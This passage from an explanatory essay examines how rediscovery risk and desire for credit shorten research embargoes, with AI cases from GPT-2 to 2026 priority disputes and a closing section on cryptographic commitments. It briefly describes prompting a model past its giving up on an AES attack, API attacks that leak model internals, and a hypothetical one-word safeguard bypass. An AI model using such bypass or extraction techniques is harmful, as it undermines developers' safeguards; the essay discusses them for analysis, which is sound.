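In the worked example, a holder who expects to lose 59 percent of the credit will publish immediately if she thinks λ is above about 4 percent a month. If she expects to lose 21 percent, the threshold rises to almost 12 percent. A rumour about a rival could easily push her estimate across such a threshold. If the rival hears that she is getting nervous, he has more reason to publish too, and both can end up hurrying only because each fears the other might publish first.

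Holders may not do better if they find out how close their rivals are. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models competitors who can cut corners on safety to win a race. They take more risks if they learn that they are close together and compete less if they learn that they are far apart. In the model, making everyone's capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. The model is about building a technology, not getting credit for a paper. If it also applies to credit, holders have a reason to tell one another more, because Hill and Stein found that losers of very close races lost no citations, so a small lead is worth less than holders suppose.

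### Several teams with one secret

Suppose n teams have found the same dangerous method and kept it secret. If each team discloses it at a rate of μ a month, independently of the others, the first disclosure comes at a rate of nμ, and the secret lasts 1/(nμ) months on average. With μ at 2 percent, one team would keep the secret for an average of 50 months, but five teams would keep it for only 10. The chance that a six-month embargo holds falls from 89 percent with one team to 55 percent with five.

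Each of the five teams also has four rivals. If each rival has a 2 percent chance of giving way in a given month, the team faces a λ of about 8 percent a month from them alone, slightly above the rate the surveyed biologists feared. At that rate, teams that expected to lose 59 percent of the credit would all publish immediately, even though each was willing to wait when considered alone. The 2 percent assumption therefore no longer holds once teams take one another into account.

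Secrets held by many people are hard to keep even when nobody wants credit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which anyone can take some action alone and everyone wants only what is best for the public. Each member estimates the action's effects separately and makes honest mistakes. The person with the most optimistic estimate acts, so the group acts too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

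In their example, the action would do one unit of net harm, and each agent's estimate of its value contains a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. One agent deciding alone would wrongly judge the action beneficial about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent. Mistakes in the other direction matter less, because if publishing is a good idea, only one team needs to do it.

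Credit makes the curse worse by lowering the standard each team applies. If each of the four teams would accept half a unit of net harm to publish first, the chance that at least one publishes rises from 50 to 77 percent. Bostrom and colleagues mention that scientists win honours and prizes through originality and precedence. They suggest that science may now have little bias against acting alone, so the curse may be a greater danger in science than it once was.

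Bostrom and colleagues recommend that teams in this position become less willing to act alone, and suggest several ways to do so. The teams could share their reasoning, but they may not know who the others are, and they may have to describe the finding they are trying to withhold. A team could instead adjust its own estimate privately, by asking how good publication would be if every other team had considered it and decided against it. Under one set of assumptions, two teams should publish only if their own estimate is at least 0.54 units above zero, and four teams only if it is at least 1. Most researchers could not do that calculation for a real finding, but they could follow their simpler suggestion of publishing only if they think most of the people able to publish would vote for it.

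Voting can also block disclosures that would do good, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, yet many now think Daniel Ellsberg was right to reveal what they contained about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have done more good than harm historically, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that concession. The objection is strongest when the people voting benefit from keeping the secret. If everyone who knew about a model's flaw worked for its developer, a vote among them would be a poor guide to the public interest. The objection is much weaker when the voters are competing teams that all lose something by staying silent.

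Scientists have sometimes managed to delay research together. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But these scientists were postponing experiments, and probably few of them had finished results that a rival might publish first.

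In the 1970s, Hill and Stein report, structural biologists announced which protein crystals they had grown, and rivals usually left them to work out the structure. This convention lowered λ without revealing the result, but it collapsed when the field grew too large. It would suit dangerous AI findings badly, because attackers who learned that a method exists might decide it was worth looking for.

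### How often others find the same thing

The best evidence on λ for dangerous findings comes from software security. Governments and companies sometimes keep quiet about a *zero-day vulnerability*, a software flaw with no public fix. They have to guess how soon somebody else will find it, much as an AI team does with a finding it withholds.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) dating from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders still did not know about over half of them. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile. That is about 0.5 percent a month, even lower than the measured rate for protein structures.

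The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter survived for no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted whether its life would be long or short. This suggests that someone holding a secret will struggle to judge how safe it is, since even experts with good records could not tell which secrets would last.

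Schneier (2017), in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, reports much higher rates from his study with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that at least two people or groups had independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. If the risk were constant, that would be 1.4 to 1.9 percent a month.

The two studies looked at different things. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that their owners wanted to keep secret, and they could count a rediscovery only once somebody had made it public. Changing the time period can also greatly change the apparent rate of rediscovery, as Herr and Ablon (2017) point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

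Rates also differ a great deal between products. In Schneier's study, researchers rediscovered 13.9 percent of flaws in Android, Google's phone software, within 60 days and 20 percent within 90 days. That is about 7.5 percent a month, nearly the rate the biologists feared, so a holder with a flaw in software that thousands of people are examining has reason to worry. But the total was only just above 21 percent by 120 days, so few of the remaining flaws were rediscovered in the fourth month. Part of that slowdown may have come from companies fixing flaws, which left nothing to find. If AI findings follow the same pattern for other reasons, a holder's risk is greatest soon after the discovery, when several groups are working from the same recent papers, and she can worry somewhat less if nobody has published after a few months.

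These rates are not quite λ, because a rival takes the holder's credit only by publishing. An attacker who finds the same flaw and uses it quietly does a great deal of harm but takes no credit. Rediscovery by attackers therefore makes silence less useful without making it any more damaging to the holder's career.

### When AI systems do the searching

The software figures end in 2016, before AI systems could do much of this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that suggest rediscovery is getting easier. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's language models, produced both mostly without human help.

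One result was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. The model found and checked a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics HAWK uses.

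The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to learn about the full cipher. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, again for about $100,000. Neither attack threatens any system in use.

These were original discoveries, so they don't show how often results are rediscovered. They suggest that the number of potential rivals may no longer depend on the number of specialists. If a non-specialist can get such a result with a good model and $100,000, anyone with the same access and budget could. Many of them would use the same few models, which might lead them to the same ideas at about the same time. There is more direct evidence that a secret can be short-lived, because other researchers took only about two months to reproduce circuits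 whose details Google had withheld.

The AES work also shows how a rumour could help a rival. In the early runs, the model gave up because it concluded that such a well-studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left to find. A researcher got past this by writing that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Someone who had heard that an attack existed would have known to keep trying. Knowing that a transistor was possible would have helped only organisations with skilled engineers, but an AI system might let many more groups benefit from a similar hint.

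Some results still take a long time to check. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. A rival who found the same attack would need about as long to check it before publishing safely, which gives the team delaying publication a little protection. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it. A trick that removes a language model's safeguards is probably closer to HAWK, since anyone can try it and see whether the model complies.

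Easier research may also change how long scientists choose to wait, but it is uncertain whether they would wait more or less. AI systems could make researchers better at both discovering and developing ideas, and in the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, these two improvements have contrasting effects on the quality of what researchers publish.

If λ is rising, a holder has to consider next month's risk as well as today's. If the measured rate in the worked example doubled every four months, she would wait a little under nine months instead of 14. She might also stop waiting sooner because she no longer trusts past figures, and in this field she would have good reason not to. By Anthropic's account, AI systems went in about a year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

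### "Someone will publish it anyway"

Holders who want to stop waiting can often argue that someone else will soon find the same result. This is partly true, because a high rediscovery rate makes waiting less useful to the public as well as riskier for the holder. But the two effects differ greatly in size.

If others publish the same finding at a constant monthly rate λ, a planned six-month embargo keeps it secret for (1 − e^(−6λ))/λ months on average. The table gives this average for the rates above.

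| Evidence | Chance that others find it | Monthly rate | Average secrecy from a six-month embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled software flaws | 5.7% in a year | 0.5% | 5.9 months |
| Protein structures, as measured | 3% in four months | 0.8% | 5.9 months |
| Reported software flaws | 15–20% in a year | 1.4–1.9% | 5.7–5.8 months |
| Android flaws | 20% in 90 days | 7.5% | 4.8 months |
| Protein structures, as biologists believed | 27% in four months | 7.9% | 4.8 months |

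If the rate of being beaten is the one biologists believed, rather than the one measured for protein structures, the holder's expected loss to rivals is ten times as large, but the average period of secrecy is only about a month shorter. At any of these rates, a six-month embargo gives developers most of the six months to prepare. A holder who publishes at once because somebody else might do so guarantees that developers lose that time.

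The argument is much stronger when λ is very high. At 50 percent a month, a six-month embargo provides less than two months of secrecy on average, which may be too short for developers to fix anything. The argument is also sound when attackers already have the finding, because silence then mainly keeps the victims ignorant. Schneier and his co-authors estimated that up to a third of the zero-day vulnerabilities detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. The American debate over disclosing these flaws also depends on how often they are rediscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom choose to disclose them.

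A holder can test her motives by imagining that she would receive full credit whenever the result came out. The danger to the public and the chance of a rival publishing would stay the same. In the worked example, the frightened holder publishes at once, but with her credit guaranteed she would wait about 17 months. Her real reason for publishing at once is therefore the credit, even if she sincerely believes it is that the result will come out anyway. A holder who would still publish at once has a reason that does not depend on her career, such as a belief that attackers are already using the method.

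A researcher can be right that others will make the same discovery and still overestimate the danger of waiting. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

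A researcher withholding a method who really expects others to rediscover it within weeks has good reason to immediately warn the people who could fix the problem. She can warn them without publishing the method, and if she wants to publish it the same day, that probably has more to do with getting credit for being first.

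## AI embargoes that ended early or came close to it

Holders rarely explain in public why they stopped waiting, so the best-known cases are those that caused an argument or ended with two rival papers. In several, the holder was delaying publication for reasons other than danger. These cases are still useful evidence, because the temptation to publish early for credit is much the same whatever the reason for the delay.

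### GPT-2 and its two copies

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Crootof recounts that the company withheld the training code, key parts of the dataset and the larger versions. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while offering the largest, with 1.5 billion, to partners working on defences against misuse. OpenAI chose this *staged release* alone, and no other group had agreed to respect it.

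Soon after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy. They had copied it without any experience of language modelling, so many other people could too. They also argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for countering machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders.

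The students estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted much of their code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had decided against releasing a large version, partly because of OpenAI's argument, but the code they did share helped the students get round OpenAI's delay.

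There is little sign that the students sought priority. OpenAI already had the credit for GPT-2, because it had published the paper in February and withheld only the model. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, the students wanted to show that such work did not require an elite laboratory with a lot of money and PhDs. Showing this brings some recognition, but the motive fits a belief in openness better than a race for credit. The students also tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions and got no answer. A reply might have given OpenAI a chance to ask them to wait.

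Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had made his own copy of GPT-2 that June and described the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He planned to release it, then decided not to. Crootof says he wanted to help establish norms of responsible release. He gave up the chance to be the first to publish a full-sized copy, and Gokaslan and Cohen became the first about two months later.

Leahy's sacrifice in keeping his model private was smaller than it looks. In an *Addendum* to his post, he conceded that the model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, so withholding it probably prevented little harm. He had also told everyone that he had built it, so he could receive credit for both the work and the restraint. Someone who must hide a finding's existence cannot receive such credit. Crootof cites Leahy in her article as an example of the new norms taking hold.

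OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019. It said that other groups had released larger models since August, but that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The copies therefore did not shorten the official delay, though they made roughly its last two months much less useful. Gokaslan and Cohen reported that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

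Jack Clark, who worked on the original release, later had doubts about this kind of reasoning. He wrote that justifying present policy with imagined future risks is a big problem because nobody can tell how severe those risks will be (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was writing about government regulation, but a holder choosing the length of an embargo has the same difficulty.

OpenAI has since stopped treating the release of the full model as the normal last step. It sold access to GPT-3, the 2020 successor, through an online interface and never released the model itself. Most companies now do the same with their strongest models, although some still publish theirs. An interface lets a company restrict or withdraw access when it sees misuse, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model. A company can also publish a model's results without releasing the model. Business Standard's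 *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published this way in October 2026.

### Two papers three days apart

In March 2024 two teams showed that the interfaces to some language models revealed facts about the models' internal design. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* on 11 March. On 14 March Matthew Finlayson and colleagues published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which reported much the same weakness.

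Carlini's team delayed publishing its result until it had told the companies whose models were affected and a disclosure period had passed. During that period, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. The delay ended as planned, so this is a successful case of coordinated disclosure. But if the companies had needed one more week, the team's caution would have made it second to publish.

The paper would probably not have lost much credit by coming out three days after a rival's. Hill and Stein found no loss of citations for protein structures that came out within a month of a rival's, and readers could hardly have mistaken such a detailed paper for a copy made in three days. The paper would have lost more if the companies had asked for another six months.

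At OpenAI's request, Carlini's team published its results without a figure for the internal size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. This omission had no end date, but Finlayson's team published an estimate of the figure three days later. Nothing public suggests that either team hurried to beat the other, so independent discovery is the best explanation. The main lesson is that the rediscovery rate must have been high, since anyone with a paid account could look for the weakness.

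### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, and AI companies have long used its problems to test their models. In July 2025 several companies had results they wanted to announce, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models had both reached gold-medal standard. The organisers wanted a delay out of courtesy to the contestants, not because anyone thought the results were dangerous. According to The Sizzle, the concern was that news about AI might eclipse what the students had done.

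That year the organisers worked officially with some developers for the first time. They certified those companies' results and, according to GDN Online, asked them to publish on 28 July. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* quotes a 20 July post in which Harmonic, a smaller company that took part, described the same request.

OpenAI had not officially entered but ran its model on the problems separately. Its researcher Alexander Wei announced the result on 19 July. DeepMind announced its certified result on 21 July, a week before the requested date of 28 July. *OpenAI jumps gun* reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted the change of date, while Harmonic still planned to wait until 28 July.

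The companies disagreed about what the organisers had asked. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the organisers had originally asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. He also said, in a statement Willison quotes, that DeepMind had since received permission to publish.

Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a different account. He first wrote that the company had been in touch with only one Olympiad organiser, who asked it to wait until after the closing ceremony. He later described this person as a board member and said OpenAI had made its announcement at about 1 a.m. Pacific time, after the awards. A coordinator disputed the timing, but only in a message that someone else passed on. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places the announcement right after the ceremony and before the party.

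Much of this can be reconciled if the organisers gave the later date to the companies they were working with, while the one official who spoke to OpenAI mentioned only the ceremony. OpenAI would then have broken no promise, though it would still have been inconsiderate to the companies that had promised to wait. This would not explain Hassabis's claim that the request covered everyone, and nobody has published the original message.

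The evidence for commercial rivalry is fairly good. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) took the timing as a sign of how urgently the companies were competing. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer recalls that an Olympiad gold appeared on the slides when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched to the firm in 2021. A company that had used the goal to attract investors had a business reason to be the first to announce success. The researchers presumably wanted personal recognition as well, but both motives favored announcing early, and the public record is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

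DeepMind's decision is easier to understand. Once OpenAI had announced its result, news of AI gold medals was already competing with the students for attention, so another week of silence from DeepMind would have done very little to protect them and would have left OpenAI alone in the headlines. An embargo among several parties can collapse even if only one of them is impatient, because the first announcement removes most of the others' reason to wait.

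### A rumour about a Millennium problem

A more serious dispute about priority broke out in September 2026 over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians also study the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, as a step towards the full problem.

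Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic, were working together privately. By Buckmaster's account, they proved in mid-August that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. They finished a computer check of the proof a week later. They had used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI heavily, and the resulting proof was almost unreadable, so they wanted several more weeks to rewrite it. The delay was for quality rather than safety, and nobody else had agreed to it.

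OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Encouraged by the rumours and by the strength of a new internal model, OpenAI set the model to work on all the open prize problems. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI contacted the pair the next day, believing that they had solved the same problem, and learned that they had the Euler result.

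Buckmaster and Alpöge published on 7 September, with write-ups so rough that Buckmaster apologised for them. OpenAI made its own announcement 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

This is the clearest case of a rumour shortening a delay. The surveyed biologists overestimated the danger from rivals, but this rival was real and had been working for less than a week. Although the rumour was wrong about what the pair had proved, it led OpenAI to believe the problem was worth an enormous effort. Anyone withholding a result can no longer assume that a competitor starting from nothing will need months to catch up.

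Credit was clearly part of the pair's reason for hurrying. They feared that a company with far greater resources would announce first and that the public would get a misleading history of the work. But they also suspected that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, and Alpöge worked for OpenAI's main competitor, so commercial rivalry shaped the dispute from the start. The history of the work also involved credit for Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who, Scientific American reports, originally developed the approach of adding an external force.

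OpenAI's motives are harder to determine. It says it offered to release the results at the same time and recognise the pair's priority, and that it does not intend to claim the prize. It also says it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, but for an AI company that is hard to distinguish from advertising. Buckmaster and Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led the talks, disagree about what was said in private. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark. TNW had not verified either account.

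OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and notes that its Euler result, unlike theirs, involves no external force. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. There is therefore a small possibility that the discovery was not wholly independent, which outsiders cannot test.

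The hurry caused problems for both sides. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof was painful for other mathematicians to read. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI's written proof does not match its computer-checked version, which one team noticed only after two weeks of close reading. OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch. This does not make the proof wrong, and independent researchers are still checking it. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter on 11 September criticising AI laboratories for putting speed ahead of checking and attribution.

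An independent panel on mathematics and AI has since urged companies to publish mathematical results promptly. This is sensible advice for harmless theorems, because rumours have less time to spread before publication. But publishing a dangerous finding promptly would defeat the purpose of the embargo, so whoever has the result would have to keep even its existence secret.

### The enzymes that Claude found

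Two weeks later Anthropic faced a similar complaint. On 23 September, the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had found a new family of enzymes with only high-level direction from scientists. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. They occur in large viruses that infect bacteria, beside a repeating DNA pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

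Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said a few days later that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says that he first came across them in 2022. His group, which nicknamed them "jumbotrons", had not yet published its findings because it was still working. There was no agreed delay and no suggestion of danger. Anthropic's announcement ended the group's chance of being first to publish.

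Rivals scooped structural biologists who had finished projects at a low rate, about 0.8 percent a month. Even at that rate, the chance of being scooped over four years is roughly 30 percent. At the rate those biologists feared, a scoop would be nearly certain.

Mestre's complaint is about more than losing a race, because he and his colleagues had regularly used Claude for the last three of those four years. He gave it drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript on the enzymes, and his group shared with it their unpublished analysis of an experiment that Anthropic's agents also later used. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

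Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Mestre as saying he cannot prove that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He sees two possible explanations. Information about his research may have entered Claude's training, or Anthropic's scientists may have brought more prior knowledge and given more direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems, which makes the second explanation easier to believe.

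Anthropic's account of the search somewhat supports a third explanation, that Claude found the enzymes independently. The company says 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates, which it narrowed to the 20 most compelling. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the odd repeats while reading the DNA directly. But all six work for Anthropic, and a record of how a model reached an answer cannot show everything its training contributed. Mestre himself said that coincidences happen, since everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things.

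Credit matters a great deal to this dispute, but nobody has shown that it was the reason for the timing. Anthropic was introducing a new biology laboratory and had a commercial reason to present an impressive first result. There is no evidence that Anthropic knew about Mestre's work or hurried to get ahead of him.

Mestre has some dated evidence. In 2023, a company for which he had consulted filed a patent that covered the enzymes and listed him as a co-inventor. But Anthropic presents the repeats and a partner protein as Claude's key contribution, and Mestre says his group identified those more than a year ago. To support that claim, he has to rely on messages, figures and his conversations with Claude, which the *New York Times* reviewed. A sealed and dated record could have established when his group knew about the repeats, but not whether Claude had learned of them from him.

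The two disputes of September 2026 add a risk that older accounts of priority did not have to consider. A researcher who uses a commercial AI system to write up a secret finding discloses it to a company that may be working on the same problem. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) explains that the law offers her limited help. Copyright protects her wording but not her ideas, and trade secret law may not apply if a court decides that she gave up secrecy by submitting the work. The company usually writes the terms of service, which may let it keep what she enters. Regulators can still act against a company that made misleading privacy promises. A team withholding a dangerous method would do better to keep it out of commercial AI systems, or to use a system that runs on the team's own computers.

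Mestre has decided to wind down his projects with Claude and move to other models. That may make him feel safer from Anthropic, but it leaves him dependent on another company's promises.

### Sorting the motives

| Case | Reason for the delay | What ended or overtook it | Best-supported explanation | Evidence that credit was the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | The students' copy | Belief in openness | Weak |
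| Interface papers, 2024 | Time for companies to fix a flaw | Nothing, but a rival was three days behind | Independent discovery | None |
| Olympiad, 2025 | Courtesy to contestants | OpenAI's announcement | Commercial rivalry | Moderate, but mixed with business |
| Euler equations, 2026 | Time to write a readable proof | Rumours and a rival effort | Fear of losing credit | Strong, but mixed with company rivalry |
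| Enzymes, 2026 | Unfinished work | Anthropic's announcement | Independent discovery, if Anthropic's account is right | None for the timing |

Credit is not the only motive in any of these cases. It comes closest in the Euler dispute, where two researchers published before they were ready because they feared that somebody else would shape the story first, but the rival was a company competing with one of their employers. DeepMind's publication rules also reflect commercial rivalry, although they delay publication.

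Danger was the reason for waiting in only one case, GPT-2, or two if the interface weakness counts. Neither holder gave way to worry about credit. OpenAI had secured its priority by publishing its paper before the delay began, and Carlini's team kept to its disclosure period without knowing how little time it had to spare. These two cases offer some hope that holders can be patient, but many holders have neither a paper already published, as OpenAI did, nor a set date when they can publish, as Carlini's team did.

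Five cases cannot show how often worry about credit ends an embargo, and the cases that become public are unlikely to be typical. If Merton was right that scientists seldom admit to caring about priority, those who publish early for its sake will usually give another reason. Many will not have to give a reason, because outsiders could not tell that a team had planned to wait six months and published after two unless it had recorded its intended date.

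## Dating a secret finding with a cryptographic commitment

A researcher who keeps a finding secret may later have to prove that she had it before a rival published. Seventeenth-century astronomers and mathematicians often solved this problem with anagrams. In the summer of 1610 Galileo became convinced that Saturn was three bodies close together. In August he sent out a string of 37 jumbled letters, and in November he rearranged them into a Latin sentence, *altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi* ("I have observed the highest planet to be threefold"). If someone else had announced a threefold Saturn in October, Galileo could have unscrambled the letters to show that he had known since August.

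The English physicist Robert Hooke printed the letters *ceiiinosssttuv* in a 1675 book. They were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), now called Hooke's law. According to Hachette Learning's *Robert Hooke*, the anagram staked his claim to the law and gave him time to verify it before he published it in 1678. Biagioli (2012) points out in *From ciphers to confidentiality* that Hooke never explained some of his other anagrams.

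Most people who used anagrams wanted time to finish their work, but a few worried about danger. BSHM's *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* mentions that Roger Bacon hid a recipe for gunpowder in an anagram in the thirteenth century.

### One set of letters, two discoveries

The astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to solve Galileo's Saturn anagram and got *salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, a greeting to the twin children of Mars. Earlier that year Kepler had suggested that Mars might have two moons, and he thought Galileo had found them. According to Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars*, *umbistineum* is not really a Latin word, but Kepler's sentence uses the same 37 letters as Galileo's. Kepler also misread Galileo's next anagram, about the phases of Venus, as a report of a red spot on Jupiter.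 By coincidence, both wrong answers described real things, according to Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars*. Astronomers found the two moons of Mars in 1877.

If another astronomer had found those moons in the autumn of 1610, Galileo could have used his Saturn letters to claim them. Even Hooke's 14 letters can be arranged in about 1.2 billion ways. Nearly all of these arrangements are gibberish, but a longer anagram has far more of them and a better chance of making a second sentence. In 1668 the mathematician John Wallis called for an international standard to stop people from reading a cipher in a sense its author had not intended.

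Anagrams were also a poor way to keep a secret. In 1690 Christiaan Huygens sent Gottfried Leibniz the equation for the curve of a hanging chain in a deliberately simple cipher. He thought Leibniz could decode it if he really had the solution, and Leibniz did so at once. A rival who had only guessed the answer could have checked the guess in the same way. Biagioli notes that sending an anagram to more people gave better evidence of its date, but also made it more likely that one of them would solve it and take the credit.

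Small errors in ciphers also caused trouble. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli published a cipher in 1691 with one letter missing and two wrong, and BSHM reports that later historians who studied it did not mention the mistakes. Biagioli found no sign that scientists still used ciphers to claim priority in the eighteenth century, when they could instead leave a sealed note with an academy.

### Hashes and commitments

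Computer scientists have a much better substitute for the anagram. A *hash function* is a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Anyone can compute the hash quickly, and the same file always gives the same result. *Dropping hashes*, by the programmer and essayist Patrick McKenzie on his site Kalzumeus, explains the idea to non-specialists with an example that uses the popular function SHA-512. The hash of the sentence "This is what a hash looks like." begins 9ca61274. Removing the full stop changes the hash completely, and it then begins 19e38c49.

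A good hash function also makes it infeasible to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to find two different files with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) write that a brute-force attacker needs about 2^n attempts to find a file that fits a given n-bit hash and about 2^(n/2) to find a collision. SHA-512 produces 512-bit hashes, so even a collision would take about 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits.

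A *commitment* is a short public string that fixes the content of a secret document without revealing it, and that anyone can check once the holder releases the document. To make one, the holder generates a long random string r, called a *salt*, puts it in front of the document m, and computes

C = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end. She publishes C or has somebody date it, and keeps r and m to herself. When she later releases r and m, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether it gives C.

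A commitment needs to be *hiding*, meaning that others cannot learn m from C, and *binding*, meaning that the holder cannot later produce a different document that fits C. Galileo's anagram was not binding, since it also fitted Kepler's sentence. Here, a holder who could open C in two ways would have found a collision. She should also fix the length of the salt in advance. Otherwise she could later claim that the document's first word was the end of the salt, and if that word were "not", removing it could reverse the document's meaning.

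### Secrets that are easy to guess

The salt matters most when the finding is short. Suppose a team discovers that adding one particular word to a request switches off a language model's safeguards, and it publishes an unsalted hash of a sentence that names the word and the model. A rival or an attacker who guesses how the team phrased the sentence can try 100,000 words with each of 20 models. An ordinary computer can calculate those 2 million hashes in seconds, and the one that matches will reveal the word and the model.

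With a random 256-bit salt, the rival would have to guess the salt as well as the sentence, and there are 2^256 possible salts. A long document is fairly safe without a salt, because nobody could guess a whole research paper word for word. But a salt is easy to add, and the holder may be wrong about how predictable her document is.

Sometimes other people need to be able to test their guesses. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes a way to measure what language models know about subjects such as bioterrorism without publishing the answers. Experts write questions with short, exact answers and hash the answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers. An auditor, without reading any answers, keeps the questions whose hashes match and publishes them with the hashes. Anyone can then hash a model's answer to see whether it is right.

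This would not work with a secret salt, so Bricman uses the question itself as a public one. An attacker cannot prepare one list of hashes to use against every question, but can still work through the possible answers to a single question. To slow this down, Bricman uses argon2id, a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that make each hash take about a minute on one processor core. At that speed, the 2 million guesses in the example would take nearly four years.

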